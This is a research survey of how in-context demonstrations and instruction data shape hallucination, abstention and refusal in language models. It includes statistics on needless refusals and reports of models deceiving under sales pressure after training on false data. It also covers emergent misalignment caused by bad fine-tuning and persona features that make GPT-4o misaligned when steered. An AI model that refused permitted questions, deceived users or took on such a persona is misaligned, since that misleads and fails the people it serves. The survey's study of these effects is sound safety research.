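In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) tested whether it matters if a model knows the answers in its demonstrations. Models had to answer from memory on three collections of questions that each have several correct answers. The researchers sorted candidate demonstrations by how well the model answered each question. A question was "unknown" if the model got none of the answers, "half known" if it scored about 0.5, and "known" if it got them all. On QUEST, the hardest collection, too few questions counted as known, so they used the highest-scoring ones.

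Each prompt contained five demonstrations of one kind. Demonstrations that resemble the test question usually help more, so the researchers drew every demonstration from a pool of examples whose average similarity to the other questions was about the same. They also averaged the results over different sets of demonstrations, usually four. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gives), on a scale of 0 to 100.

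| Model and dataset | Unknown | Random | Half known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B), AmbigQA | 17.2 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| Llama 2 (13B), QAMPARI | 10.9 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2 (13B), QUEST | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5, AmbigQA | 20.3 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5, QAMPARI | 14.8 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5, QUEST | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

The half-known demonstrations score highest in every row, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 points. With a more lenient score that gives credit for partly matching answers, they lead in four of the six rows. Unknown demonstrations do worse than random ones in three rows and better in the other three. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that unknown demonstrations lower performance, possibly because they encourage hallucination.

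Lee and colleagues found larger differences on other tasks when they mixed three demonstrations that Llama 2 had solved with three that it had not. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 71.0% with the mixture, 68.6% with only solved examples and 62.7% with only unsolved ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 36.4% with the mixture, 32.0% with only solved examples and 33.1% with only unsolved ones. However, a model can fail to solve a problem for reasons other than a missing fact, and the examples it gets wrong may also be harder or more confusing.

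Their most convincing experiment kept the questions fixed. If a demonstration asks who was president of the United States, the answer can be a famous president or an obscure one, and both are correct. The researchers showed just one answer per demonstration and chose it by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds a text. For an answer $a$ with tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_{|a|}$ following a prompt $p$,

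$$PP(a \mid p) = \prod_{j=1}^{|a|} P(w_j \mid p, w_{<j})^{-1/|a|}.$$

Low perplexity means that the model assigns the answer a high probability. On all three datasets, scores tended to rise as the answers shown became more familiar. This supports choosing familiar answers, although perplexity depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the model has learned the fact.

A higher F1 score doesn't necessarily mean less hallucination, because F1 also rises when a model omits fewer correct answers. Lee and colleagues changed only the order of the answers within each demonstration. Putting the most familiar answers first instead of last raised Llama 2's recall on the QUEST test set from 18.4% to 20.8%, but precision barely changed, from 24.5% to 24.8%, so about three-quarters of the model's answers were still wrong. Alphabetical order led the model to give more answers than random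 order did and lowered precision on QUEST's development set from 23.9% to 20.5%.

Mixing known and unknown answers is therefore an easy precaution with a small benefit. There is no obvious reason for it to cause needless refusals, since none of the demonstrations declines to answer, though the experiments scored only the answers. The method requires testing the model on every candidate question, and the results may not carry over to another model. The gains were much smaller when the researchers ordered answers by what Llama 2 knew and then used the prompts with GPT-3.5.

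### Examples that are not there at all

A prompt can even refer to demonstrations that do not exist. In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) instructed models to perform tasks using an "Examples" section that was missing from the prompt. They call this null-shot prompting. Some models occasionally pointed out that the section was missing, which is the sensible response. The researchers compared accuracy on eight datasets with that of an ordinary prompt without demonstrations. The changes below are relative, so a rise of 10% takes a model from 50% accuracy to 55%.

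| Model | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Commonsense (WinoGrande) | Reading (RACE, high school) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | +11.3% | +10.1% | +3.6% | +7.0% |
| PaLM 2 for Chat | +2.3% | +7.0% | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +15.2% | −1.8% | −1.2% | +1.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −1.5% | −24.1% | +0.4% | −0.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | +10.5% | −2.1% | +14.8% | +0.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +2.1% | −8.1% | −16.0% | −2.2% |

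The largest gain was 33.9%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a second set of maths problems. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that models hallucinate the missing examples and perform better as a result, and that a larger gain therefore indicates a greater tendency to hallucinate. In support, they note that the base versions of PaLM 2 and Llama 2 gained more than the chat-tuned versions.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because accuracy on these datasets does not show whether a model imagined any examples. The researchers also tried shorter versions of the instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept most of its gains in maths, 27.5% on one dataset and 15.9% on the other, after they removed both the command to look at the examples and the command to use them. The instruction's position also mattered. Moving it from the start of the prompt to the end increased the loss on WinoGrande from 1.8% to 69.1%.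 An odd instruction may affect how a model works through a problem or formats its answer without causing it to imagine examples. All six models are also old. The experiment does show that models often carried on with a task when the prompt referred to material that was not there.

### When every demonstration has an answer

Early experiments gave inconsistent results on whether demonstrations without any abstention make a model answer everything. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three instruction-tuned models a passage and a question, which the passage often did not answer. They used F1 to score how well each model identified the unanswerable questions, so a model lost points both for answering those and for refusing the others. On SQuAD 2.0, a standard collection of such questions, prompts with two demonstrations that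 both had answers lowered the score of Meta's OPT-IML from 43.9 to 10.0 but raised that of Google's Flan-UL2 from 46.3 to 67.7.

More recent models seem less sensitive to such demonstrations, at least when the instructions let them decline to answer. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 614 questions about 104 radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions without seeing the text, so a quarter of the questions had no answer in the reports. The instructions asked models to copy out the shortest passage that answered the question or to mark it unanswerable. On average, the models answered 17.5% of the unanswerable questions without demonstrations and 17.1% with two demonstrations that both had answers.

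This fits the Bayesian calculation, in which complete examples are neutral evidence and the instruction sets the starting odds. The average hides some variation. No model answered more than 26.0% of the unanswerable questions without demonstrations, but with them the rate reached 40.3% in one condition.

### Adding a demonstration that declines

Sinha and McDonald then added a third demonstration, with a question that the report did not answer. The question was about stones in the gallbladder, but the report described a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. The demonstration marked the question as unanswerable and explained that the report did not mention the information.

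With the extra demonstration, models answered 14.3% of unanswerable questions, down from 17.1%, but declined 14.2% of answerable ones, up from 10.5%. Across all 13 models, the demonstration removed 73 false answers and added 18. It also removed 272 answers to questions that could be answered from the reports. About three-quarters of these had been good answers, scoring at least 0.5 for overlap with the physicians' answers, so models lost nearly three good answers for every false one removed.

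The researchers also checked whether the demonstration made models better at finding the right passage. They split the change in average score into one part from questions that a model answered both times and another from questions where its decision to answer had changed:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q \in E} d_q}_{\text{finding the passage}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q \notin E} d_q}_{\text{deciding to answer}}.$$

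Here $d_q$ is the change in score on question $q$, $n$ is the number of questions, and $E$ is the set of answerable questions that the model answered both times. The average score fell by 0.0126, essentially all of it because the demonstration changed how readily models answered, without affecting how well they read.

Whether the extra demonstration is worthwhile depends partly on how often questions have no answer. If the average rates stayed the same in use and a quarter of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, it would prevent about 7 false answers and cause about 28 needless refusals. With three-quarters unanswerable, it would prevent about 21 false answers and cause about 9 needless refusals.

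The benefit was also uneven across models. Llama 4 Scout accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55 false answers. The false-answer rate fell in only 7 of the 13 models, while needless refusals rose in 12. Sinha and McDonald used a single set of demonstrations, so they cannot tell whether a different unanswerable example would have worked better, or whether some of the effect came from having three demonstrations instead of two.

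Models that rarely decline to answer can gain much more. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave five demonstrations, one with an unanswerable question, to three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They had tried other proportions and found this one the best compromise. Many of their test questions came from *AbstentionBench* (2025), which counts a response as an abstention if the model admits that it doesn't know or points out a problem with the question. The table shows percentages without demonstrations and then with them.

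| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4 → 59.2 | 18.8 → 23.2 | 48.8 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 → 45.9 | 12.7 → 12.5 | 62.4 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9 → 66.2 | 11.5 → 15.0 | 71.9 → 70.8 |

Without demonstrations, the smallest model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. With them, it declined unanswerable questions far more often, though its needless refusals also rose by 4.4 points. The 7B model did not decline any more often, but it correctly explained what information was missing on 36.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 2.3%. The comparison is between five demonstrations and none, so it does not isolate the effect of the unanswerable demonstration. The researchers used these prompts as a baseline for training models to abstain.

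A written instruction may provide most of the benefit of an unanswerable demonstration. Slobodkin and colleagues combined one such demonstration with an instruction on what to do when the passage contains no answer, which raised OPT-IML's score on SQuAD 2.0 from 10.0 to 79.3. With the instruction alone, the score was 85.4. Flan-UL2 scored 92.5 with the demonstrations and 92.3 without them. But the instruction alone also lowered exact-match scores on answerable questions by an average of 7.1%.

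Models differ in how reliably they follow an instruction to abstain. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such an instruction led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to decline all 100 questions for which they had no supporting text, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. Without the instruction, no model declined any. Every question in this test called for abstention, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly, and the test does not measure how often the instruction causes needless refusals.

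An instruction can have such a large effect because the models often seem to encode in their hidden states that a question has no answer, but answer it anyway. Slobodkin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's hidden state at the start of its response to predict whether the question was answerable. On SQuAD 2.0, with a prompt that did not mention unanswerable questions, the classifier scored 89.9 for Flan-T5, another Google model, while the model's own responses scored 37.3.

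### Declining the right questions

Making a model more cautious does not necessarily make it better at recognising what it doesn't know. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this ability with a "Refusal Index", the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A model that refuses mainly the questions it would get wrong scores close to 1, and one that refuses at random scores about 0. To estimate the index, they let the model refuse, then asked it the refused questions again and required an answer.

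Four system prompts encouraged refusal to different degrees on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. In the five models compared most closely, the refusal rate had an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.39 across the prompts, versus 0.09 for the Refusal Index. The prompts changed how often models refused but had little effect on how well they chose which questions to refuse. One exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose index varied considerably more.

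These results agree with the radiology study, where the answers models withdrew were not detectably worse than those they kept. The smallest Qwen2.5 model is a counterexample, since its refusals became much better targeted. However, it started from a very low level, and its questions often lacked necessary information, which a model can detect from the text. It may be harder for a model to detect that it never learned a fact.

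Information from outside the model can improve the decision to answer or refuse. Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. With no demonstrations, this lowered the false-answer rate by 4 points and raised needless refusals by 1 point, a much better trade-off than the unanswerable demonstration gave. The method required 13 model calls per question.

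## Instruction data with false or unsupported answers

Unlike a bad demonstration, a bad target in instruction data has a lasting effect on the model, and the standard training loss suggests how large that effect should be. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the targets for one kind of prompt add facts missing from their source, and that nothing in the prompt predicts which ones will. If the model gives unsupported answers with probability $q$, its average loss on this choice is

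$$-\varepsilon \log q - (1-\varepsilon)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q = \varepsilon$. A model trained on data with 30% unsupported answers should therefore learn to give unsupported answers 30% of the time. What users see also depends on how the software picks tokens. Drawing at random from the model's probabilities reproduces the 30%, while always taking the likelier option turns 30% into none and 70% into all. Real answers consist of many tokens, so the effect won't be this sharp, but it helps to explain some results that otherwise seem to conflict.

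### Unsupported answers in dialogue data

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether chatbots hallucinate because of their training data or because of the models themselves. They examined Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, three datasets of conversations in which crowd workers discussed a topic with a short text about it to refer to. Two linguists judged 200 training replies from each dataset. They counted a reply as hallucinated if the text did not support everything in it, even if the reply was true.

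By this standard, 62% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies were hallucinated (19.7% wholly and 42.3% partly). The totals for the other two datasets were 66.5% and 63.9%. When crowd workers judged a larger sample of 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies, the total was 74.4%.

These figures overstate how often people made up facts, because more than half of the hallucinations in each dataset were opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Few people would call "I love that film" a hallucination, even though no encyclopaedia article supports it. The rest included outside facts, both true and false. The crowd workers had little reason to stick to the text, so some ignored it, relied on what they already knew or played a fictional character. Their conversations sound natural, but a model trained on them learns to depart from the text too.

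Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the linguists judged 200 replies from each model. The table gives the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

| Who wrote the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

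GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, clearly hallucinated more than the people it learned from. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0% of its replies were wholly unsupported, compared with 19.7% of people's replies. The evidence that the other two models, DoHA and CTRL, hallucinated more than people is weaker. With samples of this size, differences of less than about 10 points could easily be chance, and only DoHA on TopicalChat exceeded the human rate by more than that. CTRL, which used special tokens to steer it towards objective and supported replies, hallucinated far less than people on Wizard of Wikipedia. But 42.0% of its replies there were supported but unhelpful, often because it copied large chunks of the source text without responding to what the other speaker had said.

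Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might amplify the fault, including patterns learned in pre-training and errors that compound as a model builds on its own output, but they did not test them. Their sampling method may also have contributed, because it chose only among the most probable tokens that together held 60% of the probability. In the calculation above, if unsupported replies have a probability of 62%, this rule excludes supported ones. Dziri and colleagues instead suspected that the most probable reply is often correct and that random sampling leads the model away from it. They also did not train the same models on cleaned versions of the dialogues, so the experiment can't show how much of the hallucination came from the data.

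### Removing the unsupported examples

One remedy is to delete the unsupported examples. Researchers have tried this in summarisation, where the training summaries can contain facts missing from the document. According to *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), filtering out these examples tends to make a model's summaries more faithful but can make them less informative. When good data is scarce, filtering may also leave too little to train a competitive model.

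One gentler method, loss truncation, trains on everything first and then ignores the examples with the highest loss. If example $i$ has loss $\ell_i$ and the cutoff is $c$, the later training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} \ell_i, \qquad K = \{i : \ell_i \le c\}.$$

The idea makes sense because a fact that is absent from a document is hard to predict from it. However, a faithful summary with unusual wording is also hard to predict, so the method may discard good examples. The method worked on Gigaword, a relatively clean dataset, but as of 2022 nobody had tested it on noisier data, where a model may have trouble unlearning what it learned in the first stage. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* proposes rewriting the faulty references instead, which keeps all the data.

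The largest reported gain from removing data comes from *Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies ClimateGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers climate questions using retrieval-augmented generation, where software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The researchers split the answers into atomic claims and had GPT-4o check each one against the passages. The passages supported only 30% of ClimateGPT's claims, compared with 48% for Llama 2 Chat, a general-purpose model built on the same base model.

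Thulke and colleagues traced the problem to part of the instruction data. Non-experts had written answers to open-ended questions and listed the web pages they used. Software later chose the passage from those pages that looked most relevant and added it to the example. The added passages supported only 43% of the claims in these answers. The researchers do not explain why, but the software may have picked the wrong passage, or an answer may have drawn on several parts of a page. Even a true, well-researched answer could therefore teach the model to make claims that its passages don't support.

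Thulke and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without various parts of the data. "Grounded" examples have passages added by the software, and "closed-ended" examples include a text in the question, such as one to summarise.

| Examples left out | Claims supported by the passages |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Grounded | 57% |
| Grounded and closed-ended | 49% |
| Grounded and open-ended | 58% |
| Grounded, closed-ended and open-ended | 53% |

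The grounded examples made up only about 4% of the instruction data, but leaving them out nearly doubled the share of supported claims. Leaving out the closed-ended examples as well lowered that share, which suggests that well-supported answers teach a model to stay close to the text it is given, even when that text is in a different form.

Unsupported answers may not explain the whole gain, because Thulke and colleagues removed all the grounded examples at once. About 1,000 of these were closed-ended questions that already contained the necessary text and had well-supported answers. Every passage the software added to them was irrelevant. A model could do well on these questions by ignoring the added passages, which is the wrong behavior when it needs to use retrieved text. Removing these examples separately from those with unsupported answers would show which group did more harm.

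The improvement also appears on other measures. On questions about climate policy documents, the share of supported claims rose from 44% to 58%. On the original questions, the share of completely faithful answers rose from 6% to 34% when measured with a different detector. Thulke and colleagues tried to validate their main metric on existing climate datasets, but the results were inconclusive. They suggest that developers could keep the faulty examples and look up a supporting passage for each claim.

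Filtering out bad examples one at a time requires a reliable way to spot them. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) tested AI judges on 3,507 examples from FaithDial, a dataset of dialogues based on source texts. The best method, which gave the judge the exact source of each answer, reached an F1 score of only 0.614 out of 1, so even this filter made many mistakes. Filtering by a general reward score for answer quality kept only 14% to 45% of the faithful answers.

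Reward models may even favour unfaithful answers. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), one open reward model usually preferred the unfaithful response when given a faithful and an unfaithful one. The paper also found that removing safety examples from the training data made models more faithful overall, mainly on safety-related content, though faithfulness on ordinary tasks fell slightly. This suggests that safety training can also cause unfaithfulness, and cleaning up unsupported answers would not fix that.

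### False answers and confident imitation

False answers get into instruction data when people write from memory and nobody checks the result. They also come from other models, which developers often use because they are much cheaper than hiring people. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports that an AI judge checked 40 randomly chosen answers from one model-written dataset and found a clear factual error in 11, or 16 counting less certain cases such as a wrong accreditation body. With so few answers and no human check of the verdicts, the true rate could be from 16% to 55%.

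Training a model to imitate a stronger one can cause problems even when the stronger model is mostly right. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on tens of thousands of ChatGPT responses that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

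Models trained to imitate ChatGPT mostly learned its style. As training data increased, the share of their responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and the share of cases in which they used a list when ChatGPT did rose from 13% to 81%. But accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. When asked how one machine-learning method improved on another, the best imitation model wrote a neat overview, a list of differences and a summary, all of them wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors.

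The models may have scored lower without losing knowledge. Reference answers in Natural Questions are only a few words long, so a model trained on long conversations may give a correct answer in a form that doesn't match. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such declines to a mismatch between the conversations and the tests. They also trained models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble Natural Questions, and accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. This gain may also reflect practice with the format more than new knowledge.

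The experiment shows that a model's answers can be confident without being accurate. In Becker and colleagues' terms, the models learned how to answer much more readily than they learned what to claim. A developer who relies on crowd ratings to choose instruction data could therefore get a model that sounds more reliable but isn't. Gudibande and colleagues add that training on answers beyond a model's knowledge may teach it to guess.

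### Details borrowed from other examples

Fine-tuned models can also turn true training answers into false ones. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama 2 and other models. Full fine-tuning adjusts all or most of the weights. LoRA, a cheaper method, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains a small correction to it,

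$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$.

The researchers measured how far each method moved a model from its base version by comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in a response. With LoRA, the change was concentrated at the start of sentences. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average difference (measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical) was 0.48 over the first 5% of a sentence and 0.13 over the rest. With full fine-tuning, it was 1.08 and 0.59, so full fine-tuning also changed the content, whereas LoRA mainly taught the model how to begin sentences.

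When asked for the longest and shortest words in English, a fully fine-tuned model answered "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". The first came from a training answer about the nickname of Spokane, Washington, which hosts a very large basketball tournament, and the second from one that mentioned the smallest unit of something. Neither training answer was wrong, but the model used details from examples about large and small things to answer a question about long and short words.

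The base model was more likely to begin the right answer. When it had to name the longest word, it assigned a probability of 61.6% to "p", the start of "pneumonoultramicroscopicsilicovolcanoconiosis", and 12.1% to "H". After full fine-tuning, the probability of "p" fell to 38% and that of "H" rose to 49.2%.

Four experts looked for the source of 1,000 hallucinated phrases from fully fine-tuned models and linked 87% of them to training examples about similar concepts. For LoRA models, they linked only 13.9% of 500 phrases to such examples. In some cases, they reworded a question to remove the concept it shared with the training example, and the model then answered correctly.

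Ghosh and colleagues call these links causal, but the links rest on the experts' judgement. The researchers did not retrain the model without the suspected examples, which would be a much stronger test. With thousands of examples to search, experts can also find a plausible source by chance, but that is unlikely to explain the large difference between the two methods, since the same risk applied to both. The percentages show where the hallucinations came from, not how many there were, so they don't by themselves show that LoRA models hallucinate less.

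Long training answers also contributed to hallucination. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples with long, detailed answers, many from expert forums. The fine-tuned model gave similarly long answers even on subjects it had learned little about. When asked about Einstein's work after 1915, it began correctly but then listed nonexistent papers on the quantum theory of zinc and silver atoms.

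The researchers then had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers and trained a second model on the shortened versions. Experts compared the two models' responses. In 32.5% of cases, only the model trained on long answers made up facts to extend its response, and in another 18.0% only that model got the core facts wrong. In 11.5%, both were accurate and the longer response was better. None of the experts' five categories covered cases where only the model trained on short answers made a mistake, so the comparison could not record such cases. Training on shorter answers probably does reduce fabrication, but less reliably than the study suggests.

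### How many false answers it takes

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of false answers in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, then had an AI judge grade its answers to about 100 new questions in the same field. The table shows the percentage of answers rated poor or dangerous after training on data with obvious errors.

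| False answers in the training data | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

According to the paper's abstract, even 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically lowers performance, but these results show almost no increase in bad answers at that level. The number of answers graded "excellent" did fall sharply with 10% false data, from 92 to 42 in health and from 78 to 9 in law. However, it hardly changed between 10% and 25%, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself, not the false answers, caused most of the drop. Checking this would require a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, but the paper's "100% correct" case is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

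The table also doesn't show that a quarter of the data can safely be false. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. By the opening calculation, a model tested this way gives the true answer while false answers are a minority of the data and a false answer once they become the majority, which is close to the pattern in the table. The same models might make more errors under random sampling.

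Subtle errors appeared to do less damage than obvious ones. With 75% false data, 10 of 100 legal answers were poor or dangerous when the errors were subtle, compared with 41 when they were obvious. The judge may have missed some bad answers, since subtle errors are harder to catch. One model trained mostly on subtle errors answered that US patents go to the first person to invent something, although the law now favours the first to file.

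Much smaller amounts of false data may affect a model's honesty. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed incorrect medical answers into ordinary instruction data and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In one scenario, a model has to sell a product that an investigation has found to contain harmful substances. When incorrect answers made up 1% of the data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% compared with the original model, and that of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 8%.

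The results on a second test were less consistent. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after training without false answers, 21.1% with 5% false answers, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Much of this variation is probably noise, since a true effect of false data should not go up and down like this. Qwen's rate rose fairly steadily, from 18.9% to 26.3% with 20% false answers.

Lying under pressure also differs from ordinary hallucination because the model can answer correctly without that pressure. Training on false answers barely reduced general knowledge. Llama scored 69.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training without false answers and 69.5% after training with 20% false answers. The false answers seem to have changed the models' answers more than their stored knowledge, much like the false demonstrations that led models to get known facts wrong.

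### Detecting and reversing the effect

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) offers an explanation for why false answers on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. Pre-training text contains many kinds of speaker, including sarcastic and malicious ones. When a model is fine-tuned on bad advice, sounding more like one of these speakers makes the target answers more probable, which lowers the training loss. But the model also picks up that speaker's other habits. This resembles the Bayesian account of demonstrations, except that fine-tuning makes the change last.

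The researchers, at OpenAI, trained GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They looked for changes inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature $j$ they calculated

$$\Delta_j = \bar a_j^{\text{after}} - \bar a_j^{\text{before}},$$

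the change in its average activity over the same prompts after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, out of 2.1 million, and tested each one by adding its direction $d_j$ to the model's hidden states with some strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_j.$$

Ten features strongly affected misaligned behaviour, which the paper defines as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

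Strengthening a feature linked to sarcasm and satire made GPT-4o state more falsehoods. Strengthening the toxic persona did not, though it made the model recommend more illegal acts. A model can therefore become less truthful without becoming malicious, and a test for malice could miss the change.

The features could still help developers screen training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice, GPT-4o showed misaligned behaviour once 25% of the answers were incorrect, compared with 75% for insecure code. But the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, when the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. This gives developers an early warning about a dataset, but only after they have trained a model on it, and it doesn't identify which examples are bad.

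Misalignment was also easy to reverse. The researchers took a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. This almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the model still wrote insecure code more often than it did after training on secure code. Good examples from any subject may correct the general change in character, but the specific error seems to need correct examples from the same subject. For instance, training on correct answers about history might not fix a model that learned false drug doses.

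Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, prevented the change instead of reversing it. From Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions associated with different personas and removed them from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on bad data. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, removing them means replacing $h$ with

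$$h - UU^\top h.$$

Removing the persona directions reduced the share of misaligned responses from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. These results are good evidence that the directions cause misalignment, but they do not show that the method would stop a model from learning a false date or an invented source, since a model can learn these without taking on a persona.

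### Noisy questions and wrong answers

Errors in the prompts of instruction data seem to be much less harmful than errors in the answers. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) used about 123,000 training examples and damaged instructions by shuffling, deleting, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. They didn't change the answers or any text that the instructions referred to. They then fine-tuned two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on versions of the data with 0% to 100% of the instructions damaged.

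The models still performed well, and some scores improved. With every instruction damaged, Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.6% on MMLU, up from 78.1% with clean instructions, and 82.0% on maths problems, down from 82.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, three of the four models scored highest after training with every instruction damaged. The smaller Qwen model scored highest with no fine-tuning. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that damaged instructions keep models from relying too heavily on particular wording.

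A smaller experiment in the same paper roughly separates the effect of instructions from that of answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets, one with answers by people (Dolly) and one with answers by GPT-4 (GPT4-Alpaca), and measured how many of its TruthfulQA responses were both true and informative. With Dolly, the model scored 32.8% with clean instructions and 36.2% with a quarter of the words shuffled. With GPT4-Alpaca, it scored 60.2% with clean instructions and 61.3% with all the words shuffled. Changing the dataset therefore mattered far more than shuffling the instructions. The datasets also differ in size and in their questions, so the answers may not account for the whole difference.

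The two kinds of error differ so much because the training loss, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, trains the model to produce the answer $y$ given the instruction $x$, not to produce the instruction itself. If "Where was Marie Curie born?" is scrambled into "born Curie where Marie was?", the model still learns to answer "Warsaw". But if the answer is changed to "Paris", every training step on that example makes the false answer more probable. Random damage to instructions also contains no consistent mistake for the model to learn. Similarly, random labels in a prompt did much less harm than labels that all followed the same wrong rule.

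Training a model on damaged inputs with their original answers only works if the inputs still contain what the answers depend on. Deleting "not" from "Which of these cities is not in Poland?" makes a correct answer false. Replacing the passage that supports an answer can leave the answer unsupported. ClimateGPT's training data may have this problem because software chose the passages after people had written the answers.

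## Training on true answers the model does not know

Instruction data can teach a model to guess even when every answer is correct, if the people who wrote the answers knew facts that the model does not.

### The behaviour-cloning argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he compared a base model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that turns the graph into answers. If the graph records that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training on that question teaches the model to report what it knows. But if the graph has no entry for the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct title, *Solo*, teaches the model to answer without knowing. Researchers use the term "behaviour cloning" for training a model to imitate example answers in this way.

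Leo Gao had described the same problem in 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Suppose a person's answer $x$ depends on a fact $h$ that the model lacks. The model can then match the person's answers only on average:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

A model that samples from this distribution in effect picks a fact at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and then answers as if it had checked. Gao adds that experts seldom need to ask for information, so a model that copies them will ask too seldom.

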